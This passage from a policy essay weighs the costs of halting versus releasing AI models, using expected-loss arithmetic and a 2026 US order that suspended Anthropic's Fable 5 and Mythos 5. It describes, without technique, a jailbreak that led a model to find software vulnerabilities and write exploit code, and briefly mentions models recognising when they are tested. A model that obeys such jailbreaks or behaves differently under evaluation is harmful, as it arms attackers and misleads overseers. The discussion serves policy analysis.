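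On this narrower test, publishing model weights is clearly irreversible, while a law can usually be reversed, at least in principle. The International Center for Law & Economics wants future AI rules to expire unless legislators renew them, and a rule that expires automatically is not irreversible. It also cites an estimate that conflicting state privacy laws cost firms more than $1 trillion over ten years, but firms stop paying most compliance costs when a law ends.

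The think tank's better evidence is about how slowly officials use the flexibility they have. This matters because a halt that officials could lift, but don't, does as much harm as a permanent one. In January 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption from rules that assume a human driver, so that it could build a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comments, and had still not decided when General Motors gave up in 2020.

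The think tank offers a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight as a model for AI. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating passenger safety until 2023 unless a serious accident happened first. Companies had to warn passengers of the danger in writing and get their consent. The industry grew, and the regulator now has flight data to base its rules on.

This is good evidence that waiting can produce better rules, but the law postponed protection only for people who had chosen to board. The regulator could still license launches and enforce safety standards to protect people on the ground, without waiting for an accident. A catastrophe caused by AI would mostly hurt people who, like those on the ground, had not chosen to take the risk.

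### Release now or test for a year?

A numerical example can settle part of this argument. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model causes a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. Keeping a safe model off the market causes a loss of 1 per year. A year of testing will reveal whether the model is dangerous. An irreversible halt lasts for the model's useful life, say 40 years. The table leaves out discounting.

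| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2% × 1,000 | 20 |
| Halt for one year, then act on the test | 98% × 1 | 0.98 |
| Halt for good | 98% × 40 | 39.2 |
| Release now, if 30 would repair the damage | 2% × 30 | 0.6 |

If the regulator can only release the model or ban it forever, release is better, because the 2 percent probability of harm is below the threshold of 40 ÷ (40 + 1,000), or 3.8 percent. If the regulator can also halt release for one year, the halt is better. It loses about 1 but avoids an expected loss of 20, even though there is a 98 percent chance that the model is safe.

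Each side is therefore right about a different case. Those who fear irreversible regulation are right that a permanent ban would cause nearly twice the loss of taking the risk, and right to prefer release when society can repair the harm for less than 49 in this example. Those who fear irreversible release are right when the harm would be permanent but the halt could be lifted.

A legally temporary halt may become permanent in practice, as the General Motors case suggests. The chance that officials never lift the halt, even after the model passes its test, weakens the case for a one-year halt. But at these stakes, the halt still has a smaller expected loss than immediate release unless that chance is about 50 percent or more.

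The example is more sensitive to the assumption that a year of testing reveals whether the model is safe. The next table changes only that assumption. If a safe model fails the test, it stays off the market for the remaining 39 years.

| What the year of testing achieves | Expected cost of the halt |
|---|---|
| Reveals the truth | 0.98 |
| Catches half of dangerous models, with no false alarms | 11.0 |
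| Catches half of dangerous models and condemns 10% of safe ones | 14.8 |
| Reveals nothing | 21.0 |

Immediate release carries a loss of 20, so the halt is worthwhile in every case except the last. Without false alarms, the tests need to catch only about one dangerous model in 20 to justify the delay. But if the tests provide no information, society bears the loss from a year's delay and then faces the same risk as before.

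If a year's halt reveals nothing, the regulator also has the same argument for waiting another year. Repeated halts can still have a lower expected cost than release, but only if each year brings at least a 5 percent chance of finding the answer. At 10 percent a year, the expected cost of waiting for the answer is about 10, half the cost of release. A regulator who can't name any research that might settle the question has a much weaker case for renewing a halt than for ordering the first one.

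The probability that a model is dangerous matters too. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the one-year halt and immediate release would cost about the same, even with perfect tests. The example also assumes that the halt works. John McGinnis, an American law professor who has long argued that existential risk is not a reason to regulate AI, doubts this. In *Accelerating AI* (2010) he argued that no government could enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, that a country that held back would give its rivals a military advantage, and that governments would do better to support research on safe AI. On this view, a country should put off restrictions at least until they could also bind its rivals.

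Suppose a foreign developer may release an equally risky model if the government halts this one. The halt is still better than release unless the chance of a foreign release is above 95 percent. If the foreign model would be more dangerous, with a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, that threshold falls to about 63 percent. Counting any military disadvantage from falling behind would lower both thresholds. McGinnis's objection can therefore defeat the case for a halt by one country, but only where a rival is close behind and likely to release its own model. The objection has less force against research, which McGinnis supports anyway, or against a halt that the main competitors agree on.

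### Some harms appear only in use

Information about harms doesn't always come from testing. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) shows that the case for delay depends heavily on the source of that information.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had earlier found that society should adopt a potentially harmful technology slowly. In their model, as Gans describes it, society learns about the harm over time, whether or not anybody uses the technology. Delay then lets society learn while giving up little, and it is especially valuable if adoption is hard to reverse. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which society can discover the harm only if people use the technology, and is more likely to discover it the more they use it.

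Gans uses two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, but with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The share of society that adopts the technology in the first period equals the chance that existing damage becomes visible. If everybody adopts it at once and can drop it later, the expected gain is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the reward for learning, since people keep the technology only if it proved harmless.

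Take a benefit of 1, damage of 10 and a δ of 0.9. Without learning, society should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm is below 10 percent. The best level of early adoption in three cases is:

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Everyone | Everyone | About 65% |
| 11% | No one | Everyone | About 44% |
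| 20% | No one | No one | No one |

In the middle row, the technology does more harm than good on average, but society should still try it because what it learns in one bad period improves the next. If adoption is irreversible, the planner tries the technology on part of the population. In the top row, irreversibility makes an optimistic planner limit adoption. Learning by use therefore leads both optimists and pessimists to adopt the technology partially.

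This is the strongest economic case for releasing AI to find out what it does, and it fits some harms well. Lab tests can't show how chatbots will change the way students learn over ten years, or what a new recommendation system will do to public debate, because the effects depend on how millions of people respond. Gans thinks lab learning works better when a technology behaves the same way in tests as in the world, as drugs and building materials usually do. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is closer to the kind of question a lab can answer, although it is harder to answer if the model recognises when it is being tested.

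The model fits catastrophic harm poorly. In the example, the damage in the first period is ten times the benefit, but society survives and uses what it learned in the second. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, comparing them to the effects of the internet, and explicitly leaves the timing of existential risk to other work. If the damage ended society, d would be far larger, and the second term in the formula would still apply only when the technology turned out to be safe. At a d of 1,000, trying the technology makes sense only if the probability of harm is below about 0.2 percent.

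Small trials don't fully solve this problem. In the model, visibility rises with use, so a trial on 5 percent of the population has only a 5 percent chance of exposing a harmful technology, and a clean result barely changes the estimate. Trials work better when the harm appears as many small incidents than when it comes from one rare event, such as a single user with the skill and intent to build a weapon doing so.

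### Waiting until it is too late

Waiting for evidence can also leave no time to act on it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. In such systems, a small failure can cascade. For example, a power cut can bring down the internet, which can then cause more power cuts. Many products now rely on the same few AI models, so one defect can appear in all of them at the same time.

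Kolt and colleagues conclude that the case for strong intervention may get weaker over time, even as the evidence improves, which runs against the usual advice to wait for better evidence. For example, closing a border can keep a disease out when there are few cases and little is known about it. Months later, officials know much more, but the disease is everywhere and closing the border achieves little.

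If a harm doubles every month, a regulator who could have stopped it at 10 cases must deal with more than 40,000 a year later. In the example above, the year of testing would still reveal the truth, but too late for the regulator to act on it, so the test would have no value. This assumes that the model stays in use during testing, since halting it first would keep the harm from spreading.

The argument doesn't show which AI harms spread like a pandemic. The comparison fits self-copying software or stolen weights better than biased hiring tools. Many things that grow quickly also stop growing quickly, and a system too complex to predict is also hard to regulate well, so early measures will often be mistaken. Kolt and colleagues accept this and want early rules to change as information arrives. They note that existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, have procedures for amendment but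 don't specify what evidence should trigger one.

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". The experts warn in both the first and 2026 editions that AI improves faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. Governments may lock in measures that prove useless or harmful if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for firm proof.

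The dilemma is most severe for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse. A duty to report serious incidents, or to let inspectors test a model before release, costs little compared with a halt and gives governments evidence they lack. Reporting and testing also make a later halt quicker, which is the aim of proposals for "radical optionality". They can't help if a government learns of the danger only after the model's weights are public.

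### Losses too large for ordinary arithmetic

So far we have assumed that the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay. Some writers think the real ratio is far higher, and that we should reason differently about very large losses.

Posner, who had turned error costs into a formula for injunctions, thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could also handle harm that cannot be undone. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004) he applied it to a particle accelerator on Long Island, which a few people feared might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. He valued the extinction of humanity at $600 trillion, which he considered a very low figure, and supposed that the accelerator had a one in 10 million chance of causing it each year. The expected loss was then $60 million a year, enough to matter in deciding whether the experiments were worthwhile. The probability was an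 assumption, and physicists thought the true risk much smaller, but under this method anyone who approves the experiments has to estimate that risk.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes special precautions against the worst outcomes. He has criticised the strong form of the precautionary principle for ignoring the risks that precautions create, but he gives three reasons for this narrower version. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected value of a catastrophic loss is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And regulators often can't assign probabilities at all.

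The first two reasons correct for predictable mistakes in calculating expected loss, so a regulator who already calculates it properly doesn't need to add a further margin. The third reason departs from the expected-loss method itself. If nobody can say whether the probability is one in 100 or one in a million, multiplying by a best guess gives false precision, and Sunstein would pay more attention to the worst case. But halting a technology has uncertain worst cases too.

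The economist Martin Weitzman found a different problem in his work on climate change, published in 2009. An expected loss adds up every possible loss multiplied by its probability, and sometimes the sum has no limit. Suppose a loss of 100 has a probability of 1 percent, and each loss ten times larger is a tenth as likely. Losses of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on then contribute 1 each, so the total depends entirely on where one stops counting. If each loss ten times larger is instead a hundredth as likely, the contributions are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total stays below 1.12.

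Statisticians say that the first pattern has a fat tail. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise when people have little experience of extreme events, because they are then unsure how widely the outcomes are spread as well as which one will occur. Under his assumptions, society would give up almost anything to reduce the risk. He took this as a warning that how much to give up depends on how bad the worst case can be, which can't be learned from ordinary data. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, including a particular way of valuing near-total loss.

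Weitzman's argument applies naturally to AI, where there are no past catastrophes to measure. But it doesn't justify spending on AI risk alone, because engineered pandemics and nuclear war may also have fat tails, and a government can't spend almost everything on each of them.

Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad avoids having to put a value on it, but makes the method useless. One in a trillion multiplied by infinity is the same as one in two multiplied by infinity, so a safeguard that cut the risk from 2 percent to 0.001 percent would appear to achieve nothing. If a halt also has some tiny chance of leading to extinction, perhaps because the model would have helped to stop a pandemic, both choices have an infinite expected loss and can't be ranked.

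Kaivanto describes this as a violation of the continuity axiom, a basic assumption of decision theory. Under this axiom, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. People accept the axiom whenever they drive to a shop, taking a very small risk of death for a modest gain. Anyone who refuses to trade a value off against anything else rejects it. Kaivanto finds this rejection in the extreme versions of both the precautionary principle and the innovation principle.

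Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues in *Rules for Robots* that people who warn about existential risk make this kind of mistake even with finite numbers. He uses the term "Pascal's mugging" for the argument that any sacrifice is justified if it slightly reduces the chance of human extinction. By that reasoning, a large enough imagined loss can justify any policy, and society could bankrupt itself "chasing phantom risks". In such cases, Broughel would set aside the cost-benefit calculation and ask for empirical evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work.

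His objection is sound against made-up probabilities. In the example of the 2 percent model, a probability of one in a billion would justify the one-year halt if the catastrophe did more than a billion times as much harm as the delay, and nobody can estimate either number well enough to trust the result. But the objection doesn't carry over to small probabilities that rest on evidence, and the probabilities in this debate are often not tiny. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A survey of opinion is weak evidence, but it is enough to show that the worry doesn't depend on multiplying a vast loss by a tiny probability.

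Broughel still accepts the strictest oversight where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He also concedes that waiting for problems to emerge may not work for existential risks, though he presumes there will be early signs. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 could count as such signs, but his standard sets no threshold for how many would be enough, and conclusive proof of an existential danger would come too late to act on.

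He also argues that society should normally prefer resilience to prevention, because prevention tends to leave it poorer. He lists eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. Resilience is clearly better in four, and either could be better in the other four. But counting scenarios is a poor way to set a default. The four that favor resilience are those where the technology is impossible or harmless, or where prevention can't succeed. The four he leaves open include those where AI threatens human survival and prevention is feasible, which account for most of the expected loss.

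Broughel's most useful point is that prevention can itself increase existential risk. A pause may slow careful developers and let a hostile state or a terrorist group take the lead. The benefit of a halt is only the damage it prevents, so a halt that reduces the risk in the example from 2 percent to zero is worth 20. If other developers carry on and the halt reduces the risk only to 1.9 percent, it is worth 1, which is about equal to the loss from the year's delay.

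## What does a wrongful halt of an AI model cost?

The loss from delay has several parts. They fall on different people, and some of them continue after the halt ends.

| Cost of halting a harmless model | Who bears it | Does it end with the halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost use | Customers | Mostly, though missed deadlines stay missed |
| Lost revenue | The developer and its investors | Mostly, if customers return |
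| Idle staff and computing | The developer | Yes |
| Security flaws left unfixed | Anyone who uses the software | Yes, unless attackers get in first |
| Delayed medical research | Patients | Not for those who die in the meantime |
| Chilled investment and releases | Other developers and their future customers | Only when firms stop fearing another halt |
| Customers who move to foreign rivals | The country's own developers | Perhaps not |

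These losses overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for a model worth $150 to her that costs $40 to run. During a halt, she pays a rival $100 for a model worth $130 to her that also costs $40 to run. The halted developer loses $100 in revenue, but society loses only $20, the difference between what the two models are worth to her. If she had no substitute, society would lose $110. Staff and computers count as a loss only while they sit idle, and a developer can usually move both to other work.

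The harm from delayed research is harder to see. If a model would help chemists find a drug that saves 1,200 lives a year, and a halt delays the discovery by a month, 100 people die who would have lived. Nobody could identify those people, just as nobody could name the drugs that Peltzman thought were missing after 1962.

The costs in the upper rows grow with each day of the halt, while even a one-day halt can chill investment:

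Cost of a wrongful halt = (loss per day × number of days) + lasting loss

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing security flaws. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

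The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

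Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Officials may also have acted on a suspicion that a China-linked group could reach Mythos through the jailbreak. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions this suspicion, but it rests on anonymous sources. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, gave a simpler explanation the day after the order, saying that Anthropic had "refused to fix" a problem that was "easily resolved", as quoted in FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

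Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government:

- early access to its most advanced models, so that officials can test them before release
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse
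- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in writing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summarized the terms, saying Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, help develop standards, and report malicious activity.

### Who lost what

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model, Fable. But they had used it for three days at most, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or use a competitor's model. Their loss was the difference between Fable and the next best tool for less than three weeks. Devlin and Jacobs make the same point about wrongful antitrust bans, and it suggests a modest loss for most people.

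Security teams had more to lose, because Mythos is, according to Anthropic, better than any other model at finding software flaws. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in the last week of June. Foreign partners were still waiting for access when the controls ended. Fable returned to the public slightly less useful than before, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CyberScoop also expects the classifier to make Fable harder to use for defensive security.

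Anthropic has not published how much revenue the halt cost it, but its later accounts imply an upper limit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, using a slightly lower early figure, puts growth over the quarter at about 45 percent, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. The last 18 days of June would then account for roughly $2.3 billion, or somewhat more because sales were rising. Since every other model stayed on sale, Anthropic must have lost only a fraction of that. If it lost a tenth, the halt cost it about $230 million in revenue and less in profit.

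The halt fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when Anthropic made a profit of $974 million. The company's third-quarter loss came from $5 billion of spending on short-term computing, not from the halt. Growth also slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which Mowshowitz attributes to weaker models, the season, and Fable's rules on keeping customer data. Anthropic had adopted those rules as a safeguard before the order, so their cost should be counted as a cost of caution in general, not of this halt.

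It is harder to tell whether individual users came back. Until 7 July subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable, and after that they had to buy credits to use it, so low use in July could reflect these terms as much as lost trust. Total revenue, at least, shows no sign that users left in large numbers.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tried to isolate the halt's effect on investors. Its central forecast for Anthropic barely changed, with annualised revenue of about $93 billion in May 2027 and a stock market value near $1.1 trillion. But its estimate of the chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from about 88 to 78 percent. The low end of its valuation range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's estimates and don't measure actual losses. Anthropic priced its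 shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the forecast made during the halt, so the feared delay did not happen.

Commentators also predicted effects on the rest of the industry. Four days into the halt, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model and that foreign customers might drift to home-grown ones. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Both predictions are plausible, but a halt this short gave customers little time to switch, and nobody can observe the investments that firms quietly dropped.

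### Was the halt a false positive?

The best evidence that the halt was a false positive is Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The halt may have prevented very little, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to Kimi K2.7, which no American order could withdraw.

Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. If so, finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous. Regulators need to know how much a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic's proposed scoring system measures this, along with how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it.

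But almost all of this evidence comes from the company whose product the government had stopped. The crucial fact of what the jailbreak exposed is disputed. The Next Web describes it as a route to the hacking abilities of Mythos, whereas Anthropic says it exposed none that were unique to Mythos. The claim that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong" also comes from Anthropic.

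Suppose the halt cost society $500 million and a major cyberattack would cost $50 billion. The halt was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an attack during those 18 days by at least 1 percentage point. A reduction that large is plausible if the jailbreak unlocked everything Mythos can do, but the halt made almost no difference to the risk if the jailbreak gave only help that anyone could get elsewhere.

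The model's quick return doesn't settle the matter either, because officials may have recognised a mistake or the new classifier may have removed a real danger. In the second case, the halt helped only if Anthropic would otherwise have fixed the problem later or not at all. Sacks's accusation implies that it would have, and Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Anthropic says it moved quickly once it had the details. Threatening a halt unless Anthropic delivered the new classifier within a few days might have achieved the same result at far lower cost.

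Some people doubted that security was the real motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" over that dispute. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that a district court ruled in August that the government's actions in the dispute were retaliatory, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. The Commerce order was a separate decision. A bad motive would make the government's alarm weaker evidence that Fable was dangerous, but it would not mean that Fable was safe.

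The public record leans towards a false positive, but it can't establish one. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- The full Amazon report would let independent researchers repeat the comparison with older models.
- Tests of the original safeguards, run by people outside Anthropic, would show whether the same technique could unlock more than it did in the report.
- Anthropic's logs for 9 to 12 June would show whether anyone had used the jailbreak in an attack. Its rules required it to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it could have checked during the halt.
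- Intelligence about the suspected China-linked group could reveal a threat that the Amazon report did not mention.
- Messages between Anthropic and officials before 12 June would show whether the company had refused a fix.

Whether the decision to halt Fable was foolish depends on what officials knew when they made it. Later proof that the model was harmless would not show that it was, just as the absence of an epidemic in 1976 did not show that the swine flu vaccination program was foolish. The officials' choice of remedy is harder to defend, because their order was about foreigners but also took the model away from Americans.

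### The GPT-5.6 release and the licensing argument

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, with Fable still unavailable, it released the model only to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so the public waited about 12 days.

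The government has no formal power to license AI models. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing before release and stated that nothing in it authorised a mandatory licence. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that a licensing system exists anyway, because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen the government switch off its rival's best product, so Conner considers its consent voluntary in name only.

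Others reached this conclusion earlier. On the day GPT-5.6 was released, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Three days later, Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's wait for approval as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case. Lutnick's wording supports them. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

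The comparison with a licence is imperfect, because an applicant for a licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who may read it or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers may therefore face the delays of a licensing system without its predictability. Axios made a similar complaint in June about case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

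Secrecy of this kind increases chilling. A firm that doesn't know what rule its model must satisfy has to leave a wide margin, like the drivers who avoid legal parking spaces near the hydrant.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the executive a clear, limited and temporary power to restrict a model. In its statement protesting the order, Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

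### Did the error last?

Easterbrook thought legal errors last longer than monopolies. If the June order was an error, it lasted no more than three weeks, less time than any antitrust precedent or cartel compared earlier.

Most of his reasons for expecting errors to last did not apply. Unlike a Supreme Court precedent, this order came from one department, which could withdraw it on its own. Anthropic also spoke up about its product's benefits, which he had expected defendants not to do. It publicised the halt within hours, had the money and contacts to argue its case in Washington, and could point to customers who wanted the model back. A small developer might have waited much longer for the order to be withdrawn.

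Even for Anthropic, the halt could have lasted much longer. On 18 June, FutureSearch's central estimate for Fable's return was 22 July, and it gave a one in ten chance that the model would still be unavailable at the end of January 2027. An official estimating the expected cost of a halt should use the whole range of possible durations, not just the 18 days this one lasted.

Easterbrook's argument holds up better for the effects that outlasted the order. Anthropic's new classifier still blocks harmless requests. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Every developer also now knows that the government can withdraw a leading model overnight. FutureSearch expected that knowledge to make between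 a quarter and a half of the extra downside risk remain after the model returned. The order lasted 18 days, and OpenAI had also begun asking for approval before it ended.

That lasting effect is an error only if government review does more harm than good. If early testing catches a dangerous model, the same precedent will have prevented a false negative.

### Halts that last for years

Unlike a halt of one model, a halt of all advanced AI for several years would leave customers with no rival to switch to. The losses would include economic growth and medical progress.

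Broughel argues that such losses cause deaths, because people with less money spend less on their health and safety. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question*, he estimates that one extra person dies for roughly every $75 million of lost income, so a rule that costs $1 billion would cause about 13 deaths. In his example, the rule saves 50 lives after five years, but three quarters of its cost comes out of investment that would have earned 7 percent a year. He claims that after about ten years, deaths from the growing loss offset the 50 lives saved.

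The arithmetic doesn't seem to support that date. If the lost investment grows at 7 percent and the cost of causing a death rises at 2 percent, as he assumes, the toll after ten years is about 19 deaths. It reaches 50 only after about 33 years.

The $75 million figure is also uncertain. Richer people live longer, but partly because illness reduces earnings, so the correlation between income and lifespan overstates how much losing income harms health. Shareholders in a company worth nearly a trillion dollars are also less likely than poor families to give up medical care when they lose money. Still, the figure is useful for roughly comparing the harm a halt does with the harm it might prevent. If a halt costs $1 billion and causes 13 deaths, and might prevent an attack that would kill 10,000 people, it saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 0.13 percentage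 points.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, sets growth directly against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it before switching it off for good, and keeps the income it has reached. It should stop when

Value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

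The right-hand side is 10 in this case. Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra income. How fast it rises depends on γ, the risk-aversion coefficient that also drove Gollier and colleagues' results.

| γ | Years to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
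| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

So the case for continuing depends heavily on how much people value becoming very rich. It also depends on the risk. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2 percent, the right-hand side would be 5, which is already below 6, and society should never switch the AI on.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the harm from a halt. At today's income, a year of 10 percent growth is worth an extinction risk of up to about 1.7 percent (10 ÷ 6). Extinction is therefore about 60 times as bad as losing that growth permanently, whereas the earlier examples made a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay. These ratios are closer than they look, because the earlier examples concerned a single model, and a temporary halt postpones growth rather than eliminating it.

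Jones finds that if AI also halves the death rate, the extinction risk worth accepting at γ = 2 rises from about 4 percent to between 25 and 30 percent. This is because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra income does as people get more of it.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about existential risk for decades, takes this furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone faced the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. Building it then increases life expectancy if

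(1 − probability of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any probability below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit holds only if superintelligence would deliver the 1,400 years, the alternative is never building it, and only people already alive count. If AI merely doubled the remaining 40 years, the limit would fall to 50 percent.

The second assumption matters most for a halt, because a halt can end. Suppose the risk is now 20 percent. Almost 0.8 percent of the world's people die each year, so by Bostrom's standard a year's delay is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk by more than about two thirds of a percentage point. That is a modest target if the research is going well. Bostrom finds that for many settings the best course is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more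 harm than good.

Changing the third assumption to count future generations as well reverses the answer. Bostrom did this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a ten-year halt, if one cares only about people now alive and the other cares equally about everyone who might ever live.

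These calculations are of little use for estimating the harm from halting a single model. About 170,000 people die each day, so if the June order had postponed a cure for ageing by 18 days, the delay would have led to some 3 million deaths. But the order removed two models while their competitors kept running, and probably delayed any such cure by far less than 18 days, if at all.

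## Which rules for halting AI would reduce both errors?

Moving the burden of proof between developers and the government only trades one error for the other, but some other rules can reduce the total harm from both. Better evidence helps officials tell safe models from dangerous ones, and a short or narrow halt does less damage if it is a mistake.

### Acting first and holding the hearing later

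The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, which normally means some kind of hearing beforehand. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disabled worker argued that officials should have held a full hearing before they stopped his benefits. They had relied on medical reports and his written answers. The Court told judges to consider:

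- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

This resembles Posner's calculation for licence hearings, in which a safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents would.

Eldridge lost, partly because a worker who won a later hearing would receive all the missed payments. In 1970 the Court had required a hearing before welfare payments were stopped, since a family on welfare may have nothing to live on while it waits. A large AI developer that can relaunch a halted model is closer to Eldridge, while a start-up with one product and little cash is closer to the family on welfare.

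Officials may act without a hearing if waiting would be dangerous. In 1906 Chicago health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten so that they could destroy it. The company argued that the poultry was sound and would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). But it said the owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit.

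The company also objected that nobody can examine poultry after inspectors have destroyed it. But officials who halt an AI model can keep a copy and go on testing it, so a later hearing can use better evidence than they had when they acted.

The closest precedent for an AI halt is a law on coal mines. In 1972 a dam holding back mine waste collapsed in West Virginia and killed 124 people. Congress later required the Interior Secretary to halt a mine at once if an inspection found an imminent danger to the public. A lower court blocked such halts, partly because inspectors had halted one company's mining three times and lost each appeal.

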